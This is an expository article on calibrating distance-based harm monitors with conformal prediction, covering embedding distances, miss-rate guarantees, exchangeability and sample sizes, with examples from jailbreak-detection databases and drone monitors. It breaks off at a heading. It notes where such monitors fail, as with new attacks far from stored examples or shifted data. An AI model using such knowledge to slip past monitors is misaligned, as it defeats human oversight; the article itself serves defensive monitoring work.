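# Can Distance to Known Harmful Examples Give a Guaranteed Detection Rate? Conformal Calibration of Embedding-Based Harm Monitors

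## What is a distance-based harm monitor, and what would a guarantee for it say?

A distance-based harm monitor is a program that runs alongside another system, usually an AI model or a robot, and raises an alert when one of the system's inputs, outputs or states closely resembles an example that people have already labelled harmful. Like other harm monitors, it scores each new item and alerts when the score crosses a threshold. Its score is the distance, in a mathematical space, between the item and a stored collection of known harmful examples.

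Such monitors are easy to build and extend, since anyone who finds a new harmful example can add it to the collection. But an operator who sets the alert at a distance of 0.3 cannot tell from that number whether the monitor will catch half of next week's harmful items or 95% of them. Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the early 2000s, can be used to choose the distance so that the expected share of missed harms stays under a limit the operator picks in advance. This guarantee depends on one condition about how future harms relate to the ones already collected.

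### From an item to an alert

The monitor starts with an embedding model, a trained neural network that turns an item x into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is the item's embedding, written φ(x). Training places similar items near each other, so a request and its paraphrase should land close together even if they share few words. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) tested four such models, with vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers, on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. The paper reports that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts use much the same words in much the same proportions, but their embeddings differ.

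The monitor also needs a distance measure, d. Two are common, and vectors of two numbers can illustrate both. Suppose a new item is at (3, 4) and a stored harmful example is at (4, 3).

- Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: √((3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)²) = √2, or about 1.41.
- Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is one minus the cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. Here the similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, so the distance is 0.04.

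Now move the stored example to (6, 8). It points in exactly the same direction as (3, 4) but is twice as long, so the cosine distance falls to 0 while the Euclidean distance rises to 5. This can matter a lot in practice. Euclidean distance did so much worse than cosine on jailbreak prompts that Galinkin and Sablotny left its results out of their paper. (If every vector has length one, the two measures rank neighbours identically, so the gap presumably came from vectors of unequal length.)

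The stored examples form the reference set. For each new item x the monitor computes the distance to every harmful example in that set, keeps the smallest, and alerts if it is no larger than the alert radius r:

alert when minᵢ d(φ(xᵢ), φ(x)) ≤ r.

With Euclidean distance, the alert zone is a set of balls of radius r, one centered on each known harm, and the monitor alerts on anything inside one of them.

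This recipe doesn't require text. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this monitor for small drones. A person watched flights and stopped each one that became unsafe, and the drone's state at that moment was added to the reference set. In one experiment the state was nine numbers for position, orientation and velocity, while another used learned embeddings of camera images. A software agent's state could be handled the same way, for instance as a text record of its latest actions.

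A model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes internally, are already vectors. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) uses the activations at the last position of the input, before the model starts its answer. At each of several layers, the detector finds the 3 to 11 stored examples, depending on the configuration, with the highest cosine similarity to the input and computes the share that are malicious. It averages these shares across layers and compares the result with a threshold. This is a vote among neighbours, and the store contains harmless examples as well as harmful ones, but the underlying idea is the same.

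The simplest distance-based monitor in use checks prompts against a database of known attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Known adversarial prompts are embedded and stored as vectors, then each incoming prompt is embedded with the same model and flagged if it is similar enough to an entry. The open-source tools Vigil and Rebuff both include such a database. Microsoft sells a version in its Azure content-moderation service, which uses embedding search to match text and images against emerging kinds of harmful content, whereas an ordinary blocklist would catch only exact text. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that the method is weak against new attacks whose embeddings are far from everything in the database.

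### Two ways to be wrong

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The two rates have different denominators, so one can be low while the other is high. Galinkin and Sablotny labelled each prompt by its single nearest neighbour in a database of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and measured a miss rate of 12.0% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. Averaging over the ten nearest neighbours raised the rates to 12.6% and 4.1%.

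For a fixed embedding and distance, the radius trades one error for the other. Take ten harmful items whose distances to the reference set are 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.58, and ten harmless ones at 0.19, 0.29, 0.36, 0.44, 0.49, 0.55, 0.61, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.83. (The numbers are invented.)

| Alert radius r | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60% | 0% |
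| 0.30 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 60% |

No radius brings both rates to zero, because the two groups overlap. Improving both rates at once requires an embedding or distance that separates the groups better.

The tolerated miss rate is ε and the tolerated false-alarm rate is α. An operator who wants ε = 10% could choose r = 0.45 from the table. But the table covers only twenty items the operator has already seen, and only ten of them are harmful, so the miss rate on new harmful items could be different.

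### Three things that go by the name of calibration

People who build monitors often say that they have calibrated one, and they may mean any of three quite different things.

Often they mean that somebody tuned the threshold until results on some test data looked acceptable. This is sensible engineering, but it guarantees nothing about new data. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, argue that users who choose a threshold by intuition or from a plot can't tell how often it will flag normal items by mistake.

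Thresholds tuned more carefully can also produce too many false alarms. Azov and colleagues chose theirs so that at most 0.1% of harmless validation examples raised an alarm. On the test set, with the model Gemma-3, the false-alarm rate for text was 6%, sixty times the limit. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the gap, since the validation set held more than 15,000 harmless examples across text and images. Most of the false alarms came from two sources of harmless text. Azov and colleagues describe the limit as a rule for selecting a configuration and warn that the realized rate can change when the data shift. A conformal threshold might well have exceeded the limit too, because it also needs new data to resemble the old, but it comes with a stated condition under which the limit does hold.

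In machine learning, calibration usually means that a score matches observed frequencies. If a model gives a 20% probability of harm to each of a thousand messages, about 200 should be harmful. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) checked this property for nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They grouped the predictions by stated confidence, measured the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Most of the models were overconfident, and the lowest average gap for any model was 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on responses.

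Neither good calibration in this sense nor good detection implies the other. In that study, the guard model WildGuard scored 92.8% on F1 (a measure that combines the share of harmful items a detector finds with the share of its alerts that are right) for a set of jailbreak prompts, yet its calibration gap there was 34.9 points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example of the opposite case, a model that outputs the overall average for every input. If 2% of messages are harmful, a monitor that assigns 2% to every message is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

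The third meaning is a coverage guarantee, and it is the one that matters for a guaranteed detection rate. Coverage is the probability that a new item of the calibrated kind falls inside the region that calibration has marked out. For a harm monitor the region is the set of balls around known harms and the calibrated kind is harmful items, so coverage is one minus the miss rate. The guarantee then reads:

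Pr(the monitor alerts on a new item, given that the item is harmful) ≥ 1 − ε.

The examples used to set r form the calibration set, and N is the number of harmful examples in it. The calibration set can be separate from the reference set or, as in the drone monitor, the same set. Conformal prediction sets r from the ranks of the distances among the calibration examples, without estimating what harm looks like in general.

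The inequality limits misses but not false alarms, so a monitor that alerts on everything satisfies it for any ε. It also doesn't give the probability that a particular flagged item is harmful, which is what calibration in the frequency sense would provide. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that its probability is an average over the random draw of both the calibration examples and the new item. A monitor built from one particular set of examples can therefore have a detection rate somewhat above or below 1 − ε.

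Feldman and colleagues stress that the inequality holds for any measure of dissimilarity, however crude. A poor measure causes more false alarms, because r has to grow until the balls contain enough of the harms, and the larger balls also contain more harmless items. Hennhöfer and colleagues make the same point about anomaly detectors, where the guarantee depends on the calibration procedure and not on the detector.

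### What the guarantee assumes

Statisticians describe guarantees of this kind as distribution-free and finite-sample. Distribution-free means that the guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution that produces the items. Harmful prompts need not follow a bell curve or form one tidy cluster. They could fall into a dozen scattered clumps of very different sizes and the inequality would still hold. Finite-sample means that it holds at the actual number of examples in hand, where many statistical results become accurate only as the number grows without limit. Both properties matter here, because known harms are often scarce and embeddings are large. Nobody can estimate the shape of a distribution in 4,096 dimensions from 25 examples, the number of unsafe flights behind some of the drone monitors. (The number of examples does limit how small ε can be.)

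The remaining assumption is called exchangeability. A sequence of items is exchangeable if it is equally likely to have come in any order. The standard example is a well-shuffled deck of cards. The tenth card dealt is as likely to be an ace as the first, 4 in 52, because every order of the deck is equally likely. A new deck sorted by suit is not exchangeable, because you can infer a lot about a card from its position.

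Exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent. If the first card is an ace, the chance that the second is also an ace drops from 4 in 52 to 3 in 51. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads then tails has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and tails then heads has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that, for two tosses, exchangeability requires only that these two probabilities be equal.

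For a harm monitor, the cards are the N harmful calibration examples plus the next harmful item to arrive. Exchangeability means that if someone removed the dates and sources from all N + 1 items and shuffled them, nothing in the items would help anyone pick out the new one. If a team shuffles 500 labelled incidents and calibrates on 400, the other 100 are exchangeable with those 400 because the split is random, wherever the incidents came from. Next month's incidents were not part of that shuffle, and new users, a new model version or an attacker who has changed tactics can make them different from the original 500.

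## How does conformal calibration turn distance into a bounded miss rate?

If exchangeability holds, the next harmful item was equally likely to appear at any position among the calibration examples, and the bound on the miss rate follows from counting.

### The rank argument

Each harmful item gets a score, a number that is low when the item resembles known harm. There are N calibration scores, plus the score t of the next harmful item. We assume for now that no two scores are equal, and sort all N + 1 from smallest to largest. Every order is equally likely, so the new score has a 1/(N + 1) chance of landing at each rank and a k/(N + 1) chance of being among the k smallest.

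The operator doesn't know t in advance but does have the N calibration scores. Write s₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest of them. The new score is at or below s₍ₖ₎ exactly when it is among the k smallest of all N + 1, so

Pr(t ≤ s₍ₖ₎) = k/(N + 1).

To make this at least 1 − ε, take the smallest whole number k that is large enough:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor alerts on anything that scores s₍ₖ₎ or less, and it misses the next harmful item with probability at most ε. Ties can only help, because a new score equal to the threshold still triggers an alert. With ties, the equals sign in the formula becomes "at least".

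With N = 10 and ε = 20%, the conformal rule gives k = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the ninth smallest calibration score. A new harmful item falls at or below it with probability 9/11, or 82%. A threshold chosen to catch a share 1 − ε of the calibration examples would be the eighth smallest score, and a new item would fall at or below that with probability 8/11, or 73%, which is short of the 80% the operator wanted. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the difference as a small correction to the obvious estimate. The threshold may miss at most a share ε − (1 − ε)/N of the calibration examples, which is 12% here, so it may miss one of the ten but not two. The correction shrinks as N grows, but it matters when an operator has only a few dozen harmful examples.

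When the formula gives a k larger than N, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, so the monitor must alert on everything to guarantee the bound on the miss rate.

### Two sets of examples, or one

The argument needs exchangeable scores, and exchangeable items don't automatically produce them. It depends on how the operator computes the scores.

The simplest safe method is split calibration. The operator randomly divides the harmful examples into a reference set and a calibration set, then measures the distance from each calibration example to its nearest neighbour in the reference set. Because the reference set is fixed, the same function scores the calibration examples and the next harmful item, and shuffling the items only shuffles their scores. The rank argument therefore applies, and the alert radius r is the k-th smallest calibration distance.

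Split calibration gave warning systems a bounded miss rate before anyone applied it to nearest-neighbour monitors. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; first version 2021) takes an existing safety score as given. In its driver-alert example, a model forecast how far away another vehicle would be a few moments later, and the score was that distance, weighted so that vehicles in the car's path counted as closer. Luo, Zhao and colleagues computed the score for situations that turned out to be unsafe and set the alert threshold from the ranks of those scores. Their rule rounds k down where the formula above rounds it up, so their bound on the miss rate is ε + 1/(N + 1). With 50 unsafe examples, setting ε to 5% guarantees a miss rate of at most 7%, so an operator who needs 5% has to enter a smaller ε.

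Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded driving in Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. The miss rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the bound. In a second application, a robot had to warn when it was about to drop or miss an object it was picking up, and setting ε to 5% produced a miss rate of 5%. When they replaced the robot's score with random noise, the miss rate still stayed within the bound, but the system raised an alert in at least 90% of the cases where nothing was wrong.

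Two further points from that work apply to any monitor calibrated this way. First, the calculation uses only unsafe examples, so the bound does not depend on the proportion of safe to unsafe examples in the data. A team can therefore seek out harms and collect far more of them than ordinary traffic would contain, provided that they are typical of future harms. Second, the bound covers each new item separately, so if new items are related, the monitor may miss several of them together. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. It could likewise matter to a provider screening millions of messages.

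A distance-based monitor needs harmful examples to compute its score, so splitting them leaves fewer for both reference and calibration. Someone with 25 examples might keep 15 for reference and have only 10 left for calibration. It would be better to use all 25 for both.

If the reference set and the calibration set are the same, every example's nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero. All the scores are then zero, so the threshold r is zero and the monitor catches only exact copies. This is an extreme case of a problem that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe for predictive models in general. Models tend to fit their own training data better than new data, so a threshold taken from the training scores is too low.

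Measuring the distance from each known example to the nearest other example makes the scores nearly exchangeable. They aren't exactly exchangeable because each known example has N − 1 possible neighbours, while a new item has N.

Full calibration removes the imbalance by adding the new item to the pool and scoring each of the N + 1 items by its distance from the nearest of the other N. Every item is treated the same way, so the scores are exchangeable and the rank argument holds with all N examples used for both reference and calibration. The drawback is that the monitor must redo the calibration for each new item, because that item affects the scores it is compared with. With a classifier that needs training, this can mean N + 1 rounds of training per item.

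### The nearest-neighbour theorem

Feldman and colleagues proved that a nearest-neighbour monitor can skip all of this recalculation. The nearly right method, leaving each example out of its own comparison, turns out to be fully valid. It has three steps:

1. For each harmful example xᵢ, compute aᵢ, the distance to its nearest fellow among the other N − 1.
2. Sort these distances and set the alert radius r to a₍ₖ₎, the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as before.
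3. Alert on a new item x if its distance to the nearest of the N harmful examples is at most r.

If k is no larger than N, the probability that the monitor alerts on a new harmful item is at least 1 − ε. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, but its proof uses only exchangeability.

The proof compares this shortcut with full calibration. Let t be the distance from the new item x to its nearest harmful example. Full calibration adds x to the pool, which gives every old example one more possible neighbour. The nearest-neighbour distance of xᵢ changes from aᵢ to

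bᵢ = min(aᵢ, d(x, xᵢ)).

An extra neighbour can lower this distance but can't raise it, so bᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every i. If every number in a list falls or stays the same, so does the k-th smallest, and therefore b₍ₖ₎ ≤ a₍ₖ₎ = r.

Full calibration alerts when t ≤ b₍ₖ₎. By the rank argument, this happens with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. Whenever t ≤ b₍ₖ₎, we also have t ≤ r. The shortcut therefore alerts whenever full calibration does, so its detection rate is at least as high.

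Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011) had already covered an awkward conformal region with a simpler one in *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*. They worked with regions where an estimate of the data's density is high, and found an easily computed set that always contains the full conformal region and so inherits its coverage guarantee. A slightly smaller set inside the region generally has no such guarantee. Their setting is closely related to this one because distance to the nearest example behaves much like a density estimate that gives each example a very narrow bump.

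For nearest neighbours, the shortcut gives exactly the same region as full calibration, rather than a larger one containing it, if d is symmetric, meaning that the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. Euclidean and cosine distance are both symmetric. Suppose t ≤ aᵢ for some example xᵢ. Since t is the smallest distance from x to any example, t ≤ d(x, xᵢ) as well. So t is no larger than the smaller of aᵢ and d(x, xᵢ), which is bᵢ. The new item therefore passes the same comparisons under either method.

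Feldman and colleagues also proved an upper bound for symmetric distances:

1 − ε ≤ Pr(alert on a new harmful item) ≤ 1 − ε + 2/(N + 1).

Of the 2/(N + 1) in the upper bound, half allows for rounding k up to a whole number and half allows for ties. Two items that are each other's nearest neighbours must have the same score, so the new item may tie with an old one and be included at rank k + 1. When d isn't symmetric, as with scores that also use safe examples, the upper bound is slightly looser, with 1/(N + 1) + 1/N in place of 2/(N + 1).

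The upper bound rules out meeting the lower one by alerting on everything. With 99 harmful examples and ε = 10%, the theorem limits the average detection rate to 92%, so the radius is about as small as the guarantee allows for the chosen distance measure. To check both bounds, Feldman and colleagues drew 30 artificial unsafe points, built the region for ε = 10%, tested it on 1,000 fresh unsafe points, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average detection rate fell between the two bounds, although some regions had rates above 90% and others below.

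Unlike the lower bound, the upper bound requires that no two separate pairs of items be exactly the same distance apart. This is reasonable for the positions and speeds of a drone, but it can easily fail for text, where the same jailbreak prompt may appear in a log forty times, with every copy at distance zero from the others. These zero distances also lower r. The lower bound then holds only if future harms repeat old ones about as often as the logged harms repeat each other.

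### A worked example

Take nine harmful examples whose distances to their nearest fellows, in order, are

0.08, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.40.

The numbers are invented. The value 0.08 appears twice because the two closest examples are each other's nearest neighbours. With a symmetric distance, the smallest value always appears at least twice.

Here N + 1 = 10, and the table below shows the calculation for four values of ε. The last column uses the actual k to compute the two bounds, k/(N + 1) and (k + 1)/(N + 1), which are slightly tighter than those from the general formula.

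| Tolerated miss rate ε | 10 × (1 − ε) | k | Alert radius r | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 7 | 0.21 | 70% to 80% |
| 20% | 8 | 8 | 0.26 | 80% to 90% |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 0.40 | 90% to 100% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10 | none | alerts on everything |

The last row fails because it needs a tenth distance and there are only nine. The smallest ε that N examples can support is 1/(N + 1), which is 1/10 for nine examples.

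Suppose a new message is at distance 0.30 from its nearest known harmful example. The monitor alerts with ε = 10%, since 0.30 is below the threshold of 0.40, but does not alert with ε = 20%.

The monitor can report a conformal p-value instead of a yes or no. The p-value is small when the new item looks unlike the calibration examples. It equals the number of calibration distances at least as large as the new item's, plus one, divided by N + 1. In the example, only one calibration distance, 0.40, is at least as large as the new item's 0.30, so the p-value is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. The monitor alerts when the p-value is greater than ε, which gives the same decisions as the radius. Because the calibration examples are harmful, a high p-value is cause for concern, but it isn't the probability that the message is harmful.

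The alert zone here is a union of nine balls. With cosine distance, each ball is a cone of directions. A radius of 0.26 includes every vector within about 42 degrees of a known harm, and a radius of 0.40 extends that to 53 degrees.

The increase in radius from 0.26 to 0.40 comes entirely from one isolated example, and it enlarges the balls around the other eight as well. Deleting that example as an outlier would break the guarantee, because the remaining eight would no longer be a fair sample of the harms that occur, and the isolated one may be the first example of a kind of harm that will recur. Adding a tenth harm without changing r can't lower the detection rate, because the zone gains a ball and loses nothing. Recalculating r with all ten would often give a smaller radius, because the examples would lie closer together.

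### Why a learned embedding does no damage

The guarantee holds for any measure of dissimilarity d, as long as d is a fixed rule that takes two items and returns a number. One such rule embeds both items and measures the distance between their vectors, d(φ(x), φ(y)). The theorem therefore covers embeddings from a neural network of any size, even if nobody understands what the network has learned.

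The embedding must be fixed, meaning that it must not depend on the harmful examples that set the radius. If a team trains φ to pull its N known harms together until they all map to the same vector, every aᵢ is zero and so is r. A new harm that wasn't used in training maps close to that vector but not exactly to it, so the monitor misses it. Milder versions of this mistake make r too small but not zero, which is harder to notice.

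Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that the calibration examples and the new item must remain exchangeable given the data used to build the score. This holds if those data are independent of both. It also holds if one large collection of harms is shuffled, with part used for training and the rest for calibration, because training used neither the calibration examples nor the new item.

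An off-the-shelf embedding model usually meets the condition, but not always. If a model was trained on public text, its training data may include published jailbreak prompts. A team that calibrates on those same prompts is then using examples from the model's training data, which won't include next month's attacks. Choosing an embedding can also violate the condition. A team that tries twenty embeddings on its calibration examples and keeps the one with the smallest radius has used those examples to build the score, even though it trained nothing. To avoid this, the team can choose the embedding using other data, or set some harmful examples aside for a final calibration.

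Feldman and colleagues avoided the problem by training their image embeddings on safe flights only. Training the score on safe examples doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the guarantee concerns harmful items.

### From a single state to a whole run

So far each harm has been a single item. A drone, however, passes through hundreds of states in a flight, and a monitor checks every one. Successive states are not independent, because the drone moves only slightly from one to the next. This raises the question of whether the guarantee needs a special theory for sequences.

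Feldman and colleagues store only the first unsafe state of each flight, the one at which the observer stopped it. Each bad run contributes exactly one example, so the examples are independent if the runs are. Storing every unsafe state from a run would break this independence. The states would be near-copies of each other, each state's closest match would be the one recorded just before or after it, and r would be far too small for a new run. Luo and colleagues took a similar precaution with their driving data by drawing one vehicle's path at random from each recorded scene.

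Now take a new run that becomes unsafe. If the monitor raises no alert at any point in the run, then in particular it raises none at the first unsafe state. That state is exchangeable with the stored ones, so the probability of silence there is at most ε. Silence throughout the run can't be more probable than silence at one of its states. Hence

Pr(no alert during the run, given that the run becomes unsafe) ≤ ε.

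The number of states in the run does not appear in the inequality. A longer run gives the monitor more chances to catch a failure but also more chances to raise a false alarm, and the inequality does not limit false alarms.

Operators often care more about the share of all runs that fail without warning. If β is the probability that a run becomes unsafe, this share is at most ε × β. An operator who can accept unwarned failures in a share η of all runs can therefore set ε = η/β. In one data set, a person watched 100 simulated drone flights and stopped 52 of them, which gives an estimate of 0.52 for β. For η = 5%, ε is then 0.05/0.52, or about 9.6%. If the true β is higher than this estimate, the share of unwarned failures could exceed 5%, so a cautious operator would use a higher figure for β.

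### How the miss rates came out

Feldman and colleagues tested the run-level guarantee in two simulated settings. In the first, a drone started at random points around a room and flew toward a goal in the middle, steered by a planner that had no information about four obstacles. It crashed in 52% of the demonstration flights. They built the monitor 20 times, each time from 25 new crashes and the safe flights that occurred while collecting them, and evaluated it on a test set of 500 flights. For values of ε from 1/26 to 25/26, the share of flights that crashed without an alert stayed at or below ε × β, whether the score used distance to unsafe states, distance to safe states, or the difference between the two.

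In a separate demonstration with ε = 20%, none of 50 flights crashed, although the bound allowed about five unwarned crashes (50 × 0.2 × 0.52). This may be partly because an alert at any earlier state counts as a catch, so the monitor has more than one chance to warn on most flights.

In the same experiment, Feldman and colleagues compared their monitor with standard classifiers (random forests, support vector machines and neural networks). An operator can't directly set the miss rate of these classifiers, so the researchers added split calibration, training on 15 of the 25 crashes and holding back the other 10 for calibration. With 10 calibration examples, the smallest available ε is 1/11, or 9%. Their own monitor reused all 25 crashes, which lowered the smallest available ε to 1/26, or 4%.

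The second setting was closer to the text and image monitors used elsewhere, because the distances came from learned embeddings. A neural network flew the drone toward a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that looked likely to miss the gate. Each image was 50 by 50 pixels in three colours, or 7,500 numbers, which the monitor reduced to 400. The team compared four ways of doing this: principal component analysis (a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most), a variant that can follow curved patterns, a small neural network trained on the safe flights, and CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

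They split the flights at random 20 times, each time using 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights to build the monitor and the rest to test it. The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four embeddings, including CLIP, which nobody had adapted to drones or gates. The embeddings differed in how many false alarms they caused.

These results confirm the theorem in experiments designed to satisfy its assumption. In the gate experiment, the flights used to build the monitor and those used to test it came from one shuffled set. In the obstacle experiment, both came from one simulator with the same settings. Each gate test had only 15 unsafe flights, so a single split could measure the miss rate only in steps of nearly 7 percentage points, and the average over 20 splits is more reliable. In the gate experiment, "unsafe" means that one particular person would have stopped the flight.

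In both experiments, an alert at the moment of failure counted as a success, which would be little use to a pilot. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, put an earlier state into the reference set. They simulated an aircraft with uncertain handling while the pilot pushed the rudder one way for a second and then the other, and called a run unsafe once its sideways acceleration reached half the strength of gravity. From each unsafe run, they stored the readings from a quarter of a second before that moment. The proof still holds without changes because each unsafe run still supplies one example, but the bound now applies to failures to alert at least a quarter of a second ahead.

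Their embedding was a linear formula, fitted only on safe runs, that predicted the aircraft's readings a quarter of a second later from the three latest sets. Distances between predictions separated safe from unsafe runs better than distances between the raw readings. The team built the monitor from 10 sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 runs, and its miss rate stayed below ε. One alternative score, based directly on the predicted acceleration, had a miss rate slightly above ε. The team attributed this to averaging over so few data sets, since the guarantee also applies to that score.

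## How many harmful examples are needed, and how firm is the promise?

With N harmful examples for calibration, no finite alert radius can guarantee an average miss rate below 1/(N + 1). Guaranteeing an average miss rate of at most 10% therefore takes at least 9 examples, 5% takes 19, 1% takes 99 and 0.1% takes 999. This average is over possible calibration sets, so the miss rate can be higher with the one set an operator has.

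### Why a safety margin doesn't help

By the rank argument, the next harmful item has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being farther from the reference set than every calibration example. The N calibration distances don't limit how much farther it could be.

Adding a margin, say by setting r to twice the largest calibration distance, would not improve the guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. Some distributions are so spread out that each new record distance is usually more than double the last, and under these the next item still escapes about once in N + 1 times. Any other fixed rule has the same weakness, because some distribution is spread out enough to defeat it. An operator willing to assume that extreme distances are rare could do better, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

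### How far one monitor can stray from the average

With split calibration, the detection rate varies from one calibration set to another. If the examples are independent and the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, the rate follows a Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution exactly, with mean k/(N + 1). *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) traces this result to work from the 1940s on tolerance limits, which are ranges meant to contain a stated share of a population.

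We can calculate the chance that the detection rate is below 90% by imagining all possible harms ranked by their distance from the reference set. The rate is below 90% exactly when the radius falls inside the nearest 90% of harms. This happens when at least k of the N calibration examples come from that nearest 90%, meaning that the operator happened to collect easy examples.

With N = 25 and ε = 10%, k is ⌈23.4⌉ = 24 and the mean detection rate is 24/26, or 92.3%. The chance that at least 24 of the 25 examples are easy ones is

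25 × 0.9²⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9²⁵ = 0.199 + 0.072, or about 27%.

Roughly one in four teams that follow the procedure correctly end up with a monitor that misses more than 10% of harms. About 3% end up with one that misses more than 20%, based on the same sum with 0.8 in place of 0.9.

The detection rate varies less with more examples. Its standard deviation falls from 5.1 percentage points with 25 examples to 3.0 with 99 and 0.9 with 999. But the chance of falling short of 90% rises to 46% with 99 examples and 49% with 999, because rounding no longer pushes the mean above the target. The detection rate is then nearly as likely to land below 90% as above it, though the shortfalls are much smaller.

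Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, met the problem in aircraft design, where engineers want error bounds for each region of an aircraft but have few samples from some regions. They argue that the average guarantee loses much of its relevance there, because a single predictor can have far lower coverage than the average. Some variation remains even with plenty of data. Vovk calibrated a spam filter for a 5% error rate on eight random splits of one data set, each with 999 calibration messages, and the measured error rates ran from 4.1% to 7.7%. (Part of that spread comes from the test sets, which had only 1,000 messages each.)

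The Beta distribution doesn't apply to the nearest-neighbour method that uses the same examples for reference and calibration, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge. In their simulations, the detection rate generally stayed near its target and varied less when they raised the number of points from 30 to 60 and 120. However, Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, proved that full conformal prediction can average 1 − ε coverage by having nearly perfect coverage on a share 1 − ε of data sets and almost none on the rest. They proved this for some learning algorithm, which may not include nearest-neighbour search. Still, an operator who needs a proven figure for one particular monitor should hold back separate calibration examples.

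### A promise about the monitor in hand

The stronger promise has two parameters. The detection rate must be at least 1 − ε for all but a share δ of calibration sets:

Pr(detection rate ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

To meet it with as few examples as possible, set r to the largest calibration distance. This radius is too small only if all N examples came from the nearest 1 − ε of harms. Each does so with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

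N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| Tolerated miss rate ε | Minimum N, on average | Minimum N, 95% confidence | Minimum N, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

To promise a miss rate of at most ε at 95% confidence, an operator needs close to 3/ε calibration examples, about three times as many as for the average promise. The reference set needs separate examples. With 25 calibration examples, the lowest miss rate an operator can promise at 95% confidence is 11.3%.

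The same formula applies to false alarms, with harmless examples in place of harmful ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses it to audit monitors that read the internal activations of language-model agents. One benchmark had only 23 independent harmless units for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed to limit the false-alarm rate to 10% with 95% confidence, so the procedure set no threshold.

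With the minimum number of examples, the single most isolated one determines the radius. For a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, 93 examples let the operator use the second-largest distance instead, and 124 the third-largest. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a general rule for picking the rank from the Beta distribution, and a variant for the share caught in a future batch of a given size. A cruder formula in Vovk's paper is easier to compute, but with it the operator would need more than 599 examples, compared with 59 under the exact calculation.

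In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of threshold for monitors of language-model outputs. They suggest the stronger promise when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration examples, because it requires a more cautious threshold. For a bound on misses, that means a larger radius.

The stronger promise also requires the examples to be independent, because only then can 1 − ε be multiplied by itself N times. Gao points out that exchangeability, a weaker assumption, isn't enough. Suppose that only 26 incidents of some kind exist, and a team shuffles them and calibrates on the first 25. The last one is exchangeable with the rest, so the monitor still catches it with probability 24/26. But it is the only incident left, so the detection rate after calibration is either 0 or 100%. It is zero for 2 shuffles in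 26, or 7.7%, whereas the Beta distribution gave only a 3% chance of any rate below 80%.

### A kind of harm that is missed every time

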